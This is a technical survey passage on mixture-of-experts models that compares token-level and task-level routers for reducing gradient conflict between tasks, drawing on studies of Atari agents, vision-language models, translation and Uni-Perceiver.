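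Pu and colleagues' analysis of early training is harder to apply to a token-level router. It assumes that each task picks one expert at random, so with eight experts, two tasks pick the same one only one time in eight. A token-level router that chooses at random spreads every task's tokens over all the experts. The tasks then have nearly identical shares, and by the formula above their conflict hardly falls. It can't fall much until the router has learned to tell the tasks apart, and the theory they use for this later stage assumes that the tasks' inputs form separable clusters.

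### Measurements on Atari games

Pu and colleagues tested their account in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. They trained a model on eight Atari games and compared two versions of its backbone, each with four transformer blocks. One version used ordinary feed-forward layers, and the other replaced each of these with an MoE layer of nine experts. The router sent each token to one of eight experts, while the ninth processed every token. Throughout training, they computed the cosine between the gradients of each pair of games and recorded the value for the worst pair, since a severe conflict between two games can be lost in an average.

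The worst conflict was smaller for the MoE layers than for the dense feed-forward layers, both inside the layers and at their input. At the output of the image encoder, which all the games share, the MoE and dense versions hardly differed. Within the MoE layers, nearly all the conflict was in the always-on expert rather than the eight routed experts. Each game's tokens also concentrated on fewer experts as training went on. These results agree with the theorem. The claim that conflict is lowest where the tasks' routes are most nearly orthogonal is an inference from the theorem, not a measurement.

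The two versions probably differed in size as well. In Pu and colleagues' larger experiments, an MoE backbone of four blocks has 255 million parameters and uses about 56 million per token. A dense backbone of eight blocks has 57 million, so a four-block version would have about 28 million. If the blocks in the conflict test were the same size, the MoE version had about twice the active parameters and nine times the total. In that case, a larger layer might have had less conflict even without routing.

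The larger experiments came closer to a fair comparison. On 26 Atari games, the MoE model had about as many active backbone parameters as the dense one, though it also had a larger encoder. On a scale where 1 is human performance, its mean score was 0.39, compared with 0.31 for the dense model and 0.38 for 26 separately trained models. The MoE and dense models both had a median of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for the separate models, so the MoE's advantage came from a minority of the games.

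Atari games are also easy for a router to tell apart. When Pu and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations in two dimensions, the games formed distinct clusters. Captioning a photograph and answering a question about it start from the same image, so the router in a vision-language model may not get such a clear signal.

### The weights that every task still uses

Training on any task still changes the layers shared outside the experts, which are the attention layers and the embeddings that turn words into vectors. The attention layers also contribute to forgetting in sequential training. In a vision-language model, the vision encoder and the projector are usually also shared, although He and colleagues found that charts, documents and photographs benefit from separate weights in both.

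The inner product of two tasks' gradients is a sum over all the model's weights, so the shared weights limit how much routing can reduce interference. Suppose half of each task's squared gradient length lies in shared weights, where the cosine is −0.50, and the other half in MoE layers, where routing has reduced it to −0.15. The cosine for the whole model is then about −0.33, and even perfect separation in the MoE layers would only bring it to −0.25.

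All tasks share the router's weights. Two tasks may need the same kind of token sent to different experts, and a gradient step that improves the routing for one then worsens it for the other. Tasks also share any always-on expert, which developers include to hold knowledge that all inputs need, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. In the Atari experiments, the conflict was greater in the always-on expert than in the MoE layer as a whole. The formula predicts this, because the routed experts add length to both tasks' gradients but little to their inner product.

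### Conflict between tokens in one expert

Even when a router separates tasks fairly well, conflict can remain inside its experts, because tokens from the same task, or even the same image and question, may produce gradients that change an expert's weights in different directions. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Token Gradient Conflict in Mixture-of-Experts for Large Vision-Language Model*, tried to train the router to reduce this conflict. Unlike PCGrad, which modifies gradients, their method changes which tokens each expert processes.

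One method for detecting conflicts between tokens starts from MoE-LLaVA, an open vision-language model with four experts in each MoE layer and usually two active per token. Each training step begins with a trial pass that computes a separate gradient for each token on each expert that processed it, without updating any weights. The average of an expert's token gradients determines the direction of its next update. A token counts as conflicting if its gradient has a negative cosine similarity with that average.

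Yang and colleagues used only the gradients on the experts' bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In the smaller of the two models they used, which is built on a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, storing these gradients for every token takes 0.29 gigabytes, compared with 773 gigabytes for the full gradients. The cosines computed from the bias gradients usually had a correlation above 0.9 with those computed from the gradients on the full weights.

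An extra loss then pushes each conflicting token away from its current expert $c$. It reverses the sign of the router's scores, applies a softmax and treats the current expert as the correct answer:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{-s_c}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j}}.$$

In the first worked example, the token's scores were 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. If that token conflicts with the other tokens in expert 1, the loss is 3.34. If the router lowered expert 1's score to 0, the loss would fall to 1.55 and the token would go to experts 3 and 2 instead. Training adds this loss to the usual ones for predicting text and balancing the load.

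The loss contains no information about which expert would suit the token better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a token has gradients only for the experts that processed it, so its fit with the others is unknown. The formula makes the problem slightly worse because its gradient raises the lowest router score the most, which in the example is expert 4's.

When Yang and colleagues trained with the new loss alone, the gradients of tokens in the same expert became more consistent. Their mean cosine similarity rose, especially in deeper layers. After full training, most of the remaining conflicting tokens were in shallow layers.

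A normal router can leave tokens with conflicting gradients in the same expert because it scores their features, and similar features do not guarantee similar gradients. In one expert, two tokens had a feature cosine of 0.93 but a gradient cosine of −0.69. They had different correct next words, and for each token the model gave its second-highest score to the other token's correct word. Across a sample of tokens, the correlation between feature similarity and gradient similarity was only 0.27, rising to 0.36 with the new loss.

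The gains on benchmarks were small. The average score on eight image-understanding tests rose from 57.3 to 58.0 with the 1.6-billion-parameter language model, and from 62.9 to 63.5 with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a stronger vision encoder. Each training step took about 21% longer, but running the finished model took the same amount of compute as before.

Yang and colleagues expected the method to help more with more varied data, where interference should be worse. When they increased the training set from 665,000 to about a million examples, the gain grew from 0.6 to 1.1 points. But almost two-thirds of the 1.1 points came from one benchmark, VizWiz, which consists of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. Its score rose by 5.9 points, while two of the other seven scores fell. This is weak evidence that the method helps more when tasks interfere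 more.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with routers that choose experts for a whole sample. They rebuilt these routers inside MoE-LLaVA with the smaller language model.

| How the router chooses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Per token, as in MoE-LLaVA | 57.3 |
| Per sample, from a cluster of similar instructions | 56.9 |
| Per sample, from the average of the instruction's tokens | 57.2 |
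| By type of task | 55.0 |
| Per token, with the conflict loss | 58.0 |

The paper reports an average of 48.9 for routing by task type, but the eight scores in that row average 55.0. Yang and colleagues argue that routing a whole sample together cannot separate its image tokens from its text tokens, which may conflict with each other. The two sentence-level routers still scored within half a point of the baseline, so this limitation had little effect on the scores here.

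The result for task types is weaker evidence about task-level routing in general. Yang and colleagues sorted the data into captioning, question answering, text recognition and questions about image regions, and assigned one expert to each. The question-answering expert received 62% of the data and the captioning expert 3.5%. Dividing the data into tasks of more equal size might have worked better.

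The conflict loss adds no weights to the model, so the gain over ordinary MoE-LLaVA cannot come from extra capacity. Comparisons between dense and MoE models can rarely rule out that explanation.

### Separating less conflict from more capacity

When an MoE model beats a dense one with as many active parameters, the gain could come from removing conflict or from adding capacity, the same doubt that applies to Uni-Perceiver's separate weights. The MoE model stores more weights, which could help even on a single task. Matching the total parameters removes this advantage but gives the dense model more computation per token. If the MoE model wins under those conditions, the result is better evidence that separation helps, though it still doesn't show that the router separates tasks.

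*LLaVA-MoLE* (Chen, Jie and Ma, 2024), an early study of vision-language models, included both comparisons. It started from LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, froze that model and the vision encoder, and trained LoRA additions on general image tasks, documents and medical images. In the MoE version, the router chose one LoRA expert per token in each feed-forward layer, while all tokens shared the LoRA additions in the attention layers.

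A model with a single rank-32 LoRA adapter scored 306.3 on a general benchmark that sums scores for five abilities when it was trained only on general data. Adding document data lowered the score to 298.8, and adding medical data as well lowered it to 297.1. Scores on document questions rose slightly with the mixture. Training on the full mixture for twice as long gave a general score of 295.8, so under-training is unlikely to explain the drop.

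Splitting the addition into experts restored it. Chen and colleagues also varied the rank of the single addition, which shows how much of the effect capacity alone could produce. The mixture in this table contains general and document data.

| LoRA additions | General benchmark, general data only | General benchmark, mixture | ChartQA, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, rank 32 | 306.3 | 298.8 | 36.7 |
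| One, rank 64 | 307.0 | 300.2 | 39.2 |
| One, rank 96 | 307.8 | 301.1 | 40.0 |
| One, rank 128 | 309.8 | 310.2 | 40.7 |
| Two experts, rank 32 | not tested | 307.3 | 41.4 |
| Two experts, rank 128 | not tested | 313.6 | 45.3 |

The version with two experts of rank 32 beat both a single addition of rank 32, which has about as many active weights, and one of rank 64, which stores at least as many weights in total. Its advantage therefore does not come only from storing more weights. But a single addition of rank 128 also eliminated the drop from mixing the data, so more capacity can solve the same problem, though it requires more computation per token.

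The general benchmark is noisy, so it gives weak support for finer conclusions. When Chen and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5, 8 and 16 experts, the score varied between 303.2 and 311.6 without a trend. This 8.4-point range is wider than the 7.1-point gap between two experts and the single addition of rank 64. The ChartQA scores were steadier, staying between 41.0 and 42.2 for all these numbers of experts, above even the single addition of rank 128.

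It is less clear that the experts helped by separating the three kinds of data. In a version with three experts trained on all three, the router's choices differed between kinds of data in some layers but were much the same in others, and no expert consistently specialized in one kind. In the layers where the choices were much the same, the formula for conflict under routing predicts little reduction in conflict between the kinds. The experts may also have reduced conflict by separating tokens in some other way, such as by word position or type of image patch.

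Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at a larger scale in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, using models trained from scratch on text and images. These models take image patches directly, without a separate vision encoder, and produce text. The MoE versions had eight experts per layer, with one active per token. Shukor and colleagues matched the dense and MoE models by active parameters, from about 0.3 to 3.4 billion, but not by total parameters, so the MoE models stored several times as many feed-forward weights.

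At equal active size, the MoE models had a lower loss on new data than the dense models. The gap was widest for small models and narrowed as the models grew. The curves that Shukor and colleagues fitted to their best runs imply that, for the same training computation, the MoE loss was about 3.4% lower at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 2.6% lower at $10^{22}$. Interference could explain the shrinking gap, since it tends to be weaker in larger dense models, but capacity could explain it equally well, since extra storage helps most when a model has too little.

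After further training on instructions, the MoE model was slightly more accurate on question answering than the comparable dense one, averaging 48.2% against 47.6% at about 1.5 billion active parameters. Most of the gain came from TextVQA, a test of questions about text in images, where accuracy rose from 28.1% to 30.0%. But the score for captioning ordinary photographs fell from 72.0 to 69.6.

Shukor and colleagues also tried a fixed rule that sent all image tokens to one feed-forward network and all text tokens to another. The learned router did better on both captioned images and documents that mix text with pictures. It had eight networks to choose from, so capacity may again account for part of the difference. The learned experts specialised by modality in the first and last layers, but image and text tokens shared experts more often in the middle layers. The fixed rule separates the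 two in every layer, including layers where both might benefit from shared weights.

A mixture of transformers applies such a fixed rule to the attention weights too. It has a full set of transformer weights for each kind of token, but every token can still attend to the whole sequence. BAGEL, an open model that both understands and generates images, uses this design with one set of weights for understanding and one for generation. The released version has 7 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total, according to *G²TR* (2026), a later study that used the model.

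BAGEL's developers compared this mixture-of-transformers design with a dense model and an MoE model at 1.5 billion parameters. The blogger Chen (2026), summarizing their work, reports that the design had its clearest advantage in image generation, which suggests that understanding and generation need different weights. If the small version was built like the released one, it had as many active parameters as the dense model but twice as many in total. Its advantage over the dense model could then come from the separate weights or from the additional parameters.

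*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), which introduced BAGEL, also takes the released model's lead over specialised understanding models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, as proof that the design reduces task conflict. This inference is weaker because the models differ in training data and much else, and BAGEL stores twice as many weights as it uses for a token.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reached a different ranking. Its models were trained from scratch to predict text and generate images, and all of them already had separate feed-forward layers for text and images. Of the dense, mixture-of-transformers and MoE designs, the MoE had the lowest text perplexity (12.49) and the highest score (0.63) on a benchmark of generating images from detailed prompts. The study recommends learned routing over separation by hand because the experts specialise by modality anyway and the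 router can still let text and images share what is useful to both.

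## What a token-level router and a task-level router each decide

A learned router can send two tasks to different experts only if its input differs between them. In the basic MoE layer, the router's input is a single token's vector. Other routers use a summary of the model's whole input, or a task label such as "captioning" that a developer supplies with the input.

### What the router reads

Let $R(x_i)$ be what the router reads when it handles token $x_i$, and let $W$ be the router's matrix. The scores are

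$$s = W\,R(x_i),$$

and the layer keeps the $k$ highest and weights the chosen experts as before. Only $R$ changes from one kind of routing to another. Most of the definitions below come from Zhu and colleagues, who built five kinds of router into Uni-Perceiver. Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Distillation*, a study of translation models, defined the sentence-level router.

| Routing level | $R(x_i)$ | What the router reads |
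|---|---|---|
| Token | $x_i$ | The token's own vector |
| Context | $[x_i;\ \text{pool}(X)]$ | The token's vector joined to a weighted average of all tokens |
| Sentence | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} x_s$ | The plain average of all $S$ tokens |
| Modality | $\text{embed}(\text{modality}_i)$ | Whether the token is image or text |
| Attribute | $\text{norm}(W_a\, a_i)$ | A list $a_i$ of eight yes-or-no facts |
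| Task | $\text{embed}(\text{task}_i)$ | The name of the task |

Here "embed" looks up a learned vector for a label, and "norm" rescales a vector. The weights in the context-level average are also learned. In a model that generates one token at a time, any such average must exclude later tokens, or the router would train on information it won't have when the model is used.

Four of the eight attributes indicate whether the task has images or text among its inputs and among its targets. Two indicate the token's own modality, one indicates whether the token's attention is causal (limited to earlier tokens), and the last indicates whether the token belongs to the input or the target. For an input token in image classification, the attribute values are (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1).

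A task-level router receives the same vector for every token of a task, so its scores do not depend on the image or the words. After training, it amounts to a table in each layer with one row of expert scores per task. Zhu and colleagues add random noise to the scores during training, so the router occasionally sends a task to experts outside its current selection.

Under fixed assignment, a developer fills in this table instead of training it. Kudugunta and colleagues used such a model as one of their baselines. Developers can also fix the assignment by modality, as in ERNIE 4.5. In *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) call this hard routing. They report that soft routing, in which any expert may process any token, is more common in current MoE vision-language models. MoMa, described in *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert*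 (2026), gives each modality a fixed pool of experts and routes token by token within that pool.

### One photograph, two tasks

Suppose two users give a model the same photograph of a shop sign, and one asks it to "describe the scene" while the other asks it to "read the sign". The model converts the photograph into 196 image tokens, 20 of which show the sign, and these come before the instruction. Each layer has four experts and uses top-2 routing. The expert numbers below are invented.

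| Tokens | Token-level, describe | Token-level, read | Task-level, describe | Task-level, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 image tokens showing the sign | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 176 other image tokens | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 instruction tokens | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Answer tokens (12 and 3) | 2 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

The token-level router separates lettering from the rest of the street in the same way for both tasks. It routes only the word tokens differently. Even "the", which occurs in both instructions, can go to different experts, because attention has added information from "describe" in one case and "read" in the other.

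The token-level router sends 5%, 45%, 47% and 4% of captioning's selections to the four experts, and 6%, 44%, 49% and 1% of reading's. The cosine between these shares is above 0.99, so by the formula for conflict under routing, a gradient cosine of −0.50 in the dense model hardly changes. Under task-level routing, the two tasks share one of their two experts. If each task weights its two experts equally, the cosine of the shares is 0.5 and the gradient cosine is −0.25.

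This calculation gives every token equal weight, which probably overstates the image's importance. The training loss applies to the answer tokens, and its gradients reach the image tokens only through attention in later layers. If those gradients are small, the words' separate routes matter more than the number of words suggests.

The two tasks can still conflict at a single image token. Take an expert that multiplies its input by one matrix. If $\delta_A$ is the gradient of task A's loss with respect to the expert's output for token $x$, task A's gradient on the matrix is $\delta_A x^\top$, and likewise for task B. Their inner product is

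$$\langle \delta_A x^\top,\ \delta_B x^\top\rangle = (\delta_A \cdot \delta_B)\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The input $x$ is the same in both tasks, so the sign depends only on whether the tasks require similar or opposite changes to the output. If the changes are opposite, the gradients conflict, and a token-level router cannot send the two tasks to different experts because it gives identical vectors identical scores.

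Several of the other routers also fail on this example. A modality-level router distinguishes only between image tokens and text tokens. In an attribute-level router, all eight attributes are the same for both tasks, because both take in an image and text and produce text. The attributes distinguished Uni-Perceiver's tasks better because classification, captioning and masked language modelling differ in their inputs, targets or attention.

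A sentence-level router's input includes the instruction, but the plain average contains 196 image tokens and only three instruction tokens. Image tokens also dominate real prompts. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,305 image tokens and 65 text tokens in 30 prompts for Qwen3-VL, so text would make up less than 3% of the tokens being averaged. One of the routers that Yang and colleagues rebuilt avoids this problem by averaging only the instruction tokens.

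### When a token's vector contains the task

A token-level router has no task label, but attention can write equivalent information into the vector the router reads. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this is possible in a one-layer, text-only transformer in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*. Each of their tasks is a set of facts with its own sentence patterns, such as "Paris is in France" or "English is spoken widely in Canada". One attention head writes the pattern into the current token's vector and another writes the subject. The router uses the pattern to choose the task's expert, and the expert uses the subject to find the missing word.

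The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In experiments on synthetic data, Nandakumar and colleagues found that experts matched tasks much more clearly when the training objective rewarded task-based routing than under standard objectives.

Trained models show some of this structure. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, recorded the routes of 80 prompts, covering code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, through OLMoE, a text-only model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. A simple classifier, given only how often each prompt used each expert, identified the category of held-out prompts with 92.5% accuracy. Routing differed least between categories in early layers and most around layer 13. But a prompt about code contains different words from a prompt for a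 story, so the router may have responded to the subject matter rather than the task. In the shop-sign example, both tasks use the same photograph, which removes most of the difference in subject matter.

For image tokens, the order of the prompt can rule out any influence of the task. With causal attention, a token's vector after layer $l+1$ depends only on the vectors up to its own position:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

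If the image comes before the instruction, the first $i$ vectors at an image position contain only the system prompt (the developer's standing text at the start) and the image. None of them contains the instruction in the first layer, so none contains it in any later layer. The image tokens therefore have the same vectors, scores and experts whatever the user asks, and adding layers or training the router better cannot change this.

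The image usually comes before the instruction. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the typical training sequence as system prompt, image, then instruction, under a causal mask. Abhinandan and colleagues note that most developers also recommend putting the image first when prompting. Their main test model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is dense and has causal attention in its language model. Qwen Team's MoE versions belong to the same family, so when the image comes first, their routers should route the photograph's tokens the same way for captioning and reading.

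Putting the question before the image lets the image tokens carry information about the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Abhinandan and colleagues compared each image token's vector with its vector when the model received the image alone. With the question after the image, the mean cosine similarity was 0.91, and the system prompt caused the difference from 1. With the question first, the mean fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected tokens, so the vectors contained information that a router could use.

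The same change lowered accuracy from 35.1% to 27.0% on NaturalBench, a benchmark that gives credit for a group of questions only if all the answers are right, because the model made little use of a question so far from the answer. Stating the question both before and after the image restored accuracy to 35.0% and left the image vectors the same as with the question first. A developer could therefore give a token-level router information about the task without losing accuracy, although the study included no MoE models.

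This limitation comes from attention and prompt order rather than from token-level routing itself. In Gemma 3, image tokens attend to one another in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that comes later. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a dense Google model with no mask over the input, so image tokens can attend to the task. A token-level router in such a model could send the shop sign to different experts for captioning and reading. The robotics model in *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) also lets image and instruction tokens attend to each other in both directions, although it uses Qwen3-VL as its backbone.

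Identical image vectors also let a server process the photograph once and use the stored results to answer both requests. With task-level routing, the image passes through different experts for each task, so the server must process it again for the second request.

### Which tokens train the same expert

Token-level routing sends similar tokens to the same experts, even when they come from different tasks. In the example, expert 1 processes the lettering for both captioning and reading, so what it learns about letter shapes in one task can be used in the other. Task-level routing groups tokens by task, however dissimilar they are. The captioning experts process lettering, sky and the word "the", so their weights have to suit all three. This reduces conflict between tasks but not conflict between the tokens of one task, which is the kind Yang and colleagues tried to reduce.

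*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, gives a reason to route a task's tokens together. If the router assigns each token separately, each expert receives only fragments of a sequence and may fail to learn how the task unfolds over time. But the experts in that study are whole transformers. In an ordinary MoE layer, attention is outside the experts and connects all the tokens in a sequence, so the argument is much weaker.

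Token-level routing also lets tasks share experts more selectively. With top-2 task-level routing, two tasks have zero, one or two experts in common in each layer. They can share more experts in early layers than in late ones, which would suit the pattern of interference in Uni-Perceiver, but within a layer they cannot share an expert only for tokens that show lettering. A token-level router can do this when the token vectors differ enough, but it may also send tokens from tasks that ought to be separate to the same experts.

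A task-level router with 32 experts per layer can choose among 496 pairs, so even a large number of tasks can each have a different pair. With few tasks, however, most experts go unused. If the only tasks are captioning and reading, they can use at most four experts per layer, which leaves at least 28 untrained.

Task-level routing also gives each task access to fewer weights. A task can use only its own two experts, whereas token-level routing can spread its tokens over all 32 in the layer. This restriction makes the effect of separating tasks easier to measure, because a task's stored and active weights are the same, so a dense model of the active size is a fair comparison for that task.

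### Balancing tokens and balancing tasks

A token-level router can balance its load in small steps by moving some tokens from a busy expert to an idle one. Zhu and colleagues used a balancing loss for their token-level and context-level routers. They also capped the number of tokens each expert could process at an even share during training and twice that during evaluation. They used neither the loss nor the cap for the routers that read only labels.

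Bo and colleagues point out that balancing the token load across experts tends to give most experts to image tokens, which are numerous but often redundant. In the prompts that Abhinandan and colleagues counted, text made up 2.7% of the tokens. If each of 128 experts had an equal load and processed only one modality, text would get three or four of them. Text-only examples in the training data would raise that number.

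The mix of tasks in each batch also affects routing. In Uni-Perceiver's training, each processor drew examples from only one task at each step. If a developer computes the balancing loss separately on such batches, the loss pushes every task to spread evenly over all the experts, so routing no longer separates the tasks. Computing the loss over a mixture of tasks avoids this pressure.

A task-level router can only move a whole task at a time. Suppose question answering has 60% of the tokens, captioning 30% and text reading 10%, and each task divides its tokens' weight equally between two of four experts. Question answering puts 30% of the load on each of its experts, already above the even share of 25%. The other two tasks can then go to different places:

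| Where text reading goes | Load on the four experts | Balancing loss, divided by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| With captioning | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 1.04 |
| With question answering | 35%, 35%, 15%, 15% | 1.16 |

The loss favours grouping reading with captioning because both are small, even if they conflict and reading would fit better with question answering. Dividing question answering into smaller tasks would give the router more freedom, but a developer would have to decide where to divide it.

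### How many experts must be in memory

A token-level router chooses a token's experts in each layer only after the previous layer has finished, so the experts aren't known in advance. With 32 experts and top-2 routing, the server must keep up to 32 experts per layer ready. Sentence-level routing has the same requirement, since the next input may need any of them. With task-level routing, both experts are known before the request arrives, so the server can leave the other 30 out of memory.

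With 32 experts in every second layer, Kudugunta and colleagues' translation model has 533 million parameters. To translate for a single task, the task-level version needs only 155 million, close to the dense baseline's 142 million. The encoder, which reads the source sentence, shrinks from 214 million to 25 million parameters, and the decoder, which writes the translation, from 221 million to 32 million. Both versions need the remaining 98 million, which are for the vocabulary and the output layer.

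Task-level routing would save more memory in current models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which *Theia* (2026) used to caption images, has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion per token, using 9 of 256 experts. At two bytes per parameter, the full model takes up 70 gigabytes. A task-level model with the same proportions would need about 6 gigabytes for one task.

The saving depends on how many tasks the server handles at once. A server that handles a single task needs only that task's experts, but one that accepts all tasks at once needs every expert that any task uses. A server can swap experts between tasks or spread them over several processors, but both take time because they move data.

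Task-level routing can also save computation if the experts are linear, as in Uni-Perceiver, where each expert is a single matrix. The gate weights are the same for all of a task's tokens, so

$$\sum_{e \in K} g_e\, W_e\, x = \Big(\sum_{e \in K} g_e\, W_e\Big)\, x,$$

and a developer can add the matrices together in advance and run the layer as a dense one. The same works for LoRA experts, whose additions $g_i B_i A_i$ can go directly into the frozen matrix. It does not work for ordinary feed-forward experts, which apply a non-linear function between two matrices, or for token-level routing, where the gates change from token to token.

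### Task boundaries and labels

Someone must define the tasks before training a task-level router. Kudugunta and colleagues translated 15 languages into and out of English and defined tasks in two ways. Defining them by language pair gives 30 tasks, while defining them by target language gives 16, because all translation into English counts as one task. The definition determines which data train the same experts and whether a new language pair has a trained label. For example, French-to-German translation has no trained label if tasks are language pairs, but it can use the existing German label if tasks are target languages.

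Vision-language tasks have less obvious boundaries. *Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) sorted training data by hand into the same four types as Yang and colleagues, with question answering separate from text recognition. But "Is this shop open on Sundays?" fits both types, because answering it requires reading the sign. Whichever label it gets, the model can use the other type's experts only if the two types share them.

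The model also needs the label every time someone uses it. A translation service gets the target language from the user's selection. PaliGemma's pretraining data had a comparable label, since Beyer and colleagues began each task's prompt with its own prefix, such as "caption" or "ocr", to keep the tasks from giving conflicting training signals. A user who types a free-form question provides no such label, so the developer must assign one or build a system that infers it. A wrong label is more serious than a token-level router's mistake about one token, because it sends the entire input to the wrong experts in every MoE layer.

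A new task has no row in the router's table. Zhu and colleagues therefore preferred the attribute-level router, which can represent a new task with the same eight facts, although it treats captioning and sign-reading as the same task. A token-level router can process a new task without any label, but the experts it selects may not have learned anything useful for that task.

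## What direct comparisons of the two kinds of routing found

Few studies have compared token-level and task-level routing by training the same model each way. The first large comparison, from 2021, used translation models. Comparisons from 2022 and 2024 used image and language models that are small by current standards. Comparisons in vision-language models from 2025 or later are rare. The closest one, from August 2026, used a video-language model built on a language model with about one billion parameters.

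### Translation in 2021

Kudugunta and colleagues compared routers in their 32-expert translation model on 30 language pairs, each with English on one side. The training data ranged from 64 million sentence pairs for Czech to about 156,000 for Gujarati.

The encoder and the decoder can use different routers. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Higher is better.

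| Encoder routing | Decoder routing | Average | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one dense model) | None | 20.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| Fixed assignment | Fixed assignment | 17.6 | 25.0 | 10.2 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 19.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| Token | Token | 22.6 | 24.9 | 20.4 |
| Language pair | Language pair | 21.4 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| Target language | Target language | 22.9 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
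| Language pair | Token | 22.4 | 25.6 | 20.3 |
| Target language | Token | 22.3 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| Token | Language pair | 23.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| Token | Target language | 23.6 | 26.0 | 21.1 |

Most of these averages include French–German translation in both directions, which the models had no training data for. The row for routing by language pair throughout the model is less certain than the others, because its detailed scores average 22.0, not the listed 21.4.

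Task-level routing by target language beat token-level routing by only 0.3 points when both the encoder and the decoder used it. The best version used token-level routing in the encoder and task-level routing in the decoder, and it beat fully token-level routing by 1.0 points. The reverse arrangement did slightly worse than fully token-level routing, so the benefit came from task-level routing in the decoder.

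Task interference lowered the dense model's score on the language pairs with more than a million examples to 23.3, compared with 28.2 for separate models trained on each pair. On the smaller pairs, learning from the other languages helped the dense model, which scored 15.9 compared with 11.8 for the separate models. Token-level routing raised the score on the large pairs to 27.5, and the best mixed version raised it to 28.5, so routing removed most or all of the loss.

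A larger dense model without routing, Transformer-Big, averaged 23.8, slightly above every MoE version. This shows that the dense baseline's losses came at least partly from its small size, though Transformer-Big needed more computation because it used all its weights for every token.

Kudugunta and colleagues recorded which experts a token-level router chose in a larger model. For translation into English, tokens from all languages favoured the same few experts. For translation out of English, each target language slightly favoured certain experts, and in the decoder's last layer related languages such as Spanish and Catalan favoured similar ones. Kudugunta and colleagues present this as a contrast between encoder and decoder, and as a reason to route by task in the decoder. But their plots also show slight preferences in the encoder for translation out of English, so the pattern may depend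 more on the target language than on the part of the model.

### Speed and scale in translation

On 32 of Google's AI processors, the task-level model translated up to 1.87 times as many tokens per second as the token-level one. The token-level model spent 26.9% of each step on communication between processors, and the task-level model spent almost none. Removing that communication would by itself make the model only about 1.4 times as fast, so the rest of the gain must come from other savings, such as reading fewer weights from memory.

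The best version saves less memory than a version that routes by task throughout. Its encoder routes by token, so it keeps all its encoder experts and needs about 338 million parameters for one task instead of 155 million.

The usual way to get a small model from a large one is distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs. On eight language pairs, the dense model scored 25.9, a dense model distilled from the token-level MoE scored 26.9, the token-level MoE scored 28.2, and the best task-level version scored 29.0. Distillation therefore kept about 43% of the token-level model's gain over the dense model. The paper reports 32%, which matches the distilled model's gain as a share of the task-level version's gain.

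The quality advantage of task-level routing disappeared at a larger scale. Kudugunta and colleagues trained models with 128 experts and 13 billion parameters on 25 billion sentence pairs to translate 102 languages to and from English. All the MoE versions had token-level encoders.

| Decoder routing | Average | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model, 473 million parameters) | 24.5 | 18.6 | 30.4 |
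| Token | 28.4 | 20.5 | 36.3 |
| Language pair | 28.1 | 20.7 | 35.5 |
| Target language | 27.8 | 20.8 | 34.9 |

Task-level routing was slightly better than token-level routing for translation from English and worse for translation into English. Kudugunta and colleagues suggest that token-level routing let the languages learn more from each other when the output was English. That would explain the result for routing by language pair, but not for routing by target language, which scored lowest even though it used the same experts for all translation into English. A shortage of capacity fits better, because top-2 routing by target language gives the 102 into-English tasks two experts to share in each decoder MoE layer, while the token-level router can spread their tokens over 128.

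The savings in computation grew with scale. With task-level routing, the decoder for one task needed 201 million parameters instead of 6.5 billion, and the peak speed was 2.6 times that of the token-level model. At this size, task-level routing lowered BLEU by about half a point or less.

### Five routers in Uni-Perceiver in 2022

Zhu and colleagues compared their five routers in the tiny version of Uni-Perceiver, using its fully shared and task-specific versions as baselines. Every layer had experts, and each router chose two.

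| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Captioning score | Perplexity on masked text | Training time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 68.3 | 18.2 | 5.86 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Separate weights | 73.5 | 20.4 | 4.48 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Token-level | 72.7 | 20.9 | 4.96 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Context-level | 73.1 | 21.5 | 4.86 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Modality-level | 72.6 | 21.8 | 5.06 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Task-level | 73.2 | 21.2 | 4.56 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
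| Attribute-level | 73.3 | 23.0 | 4.56 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

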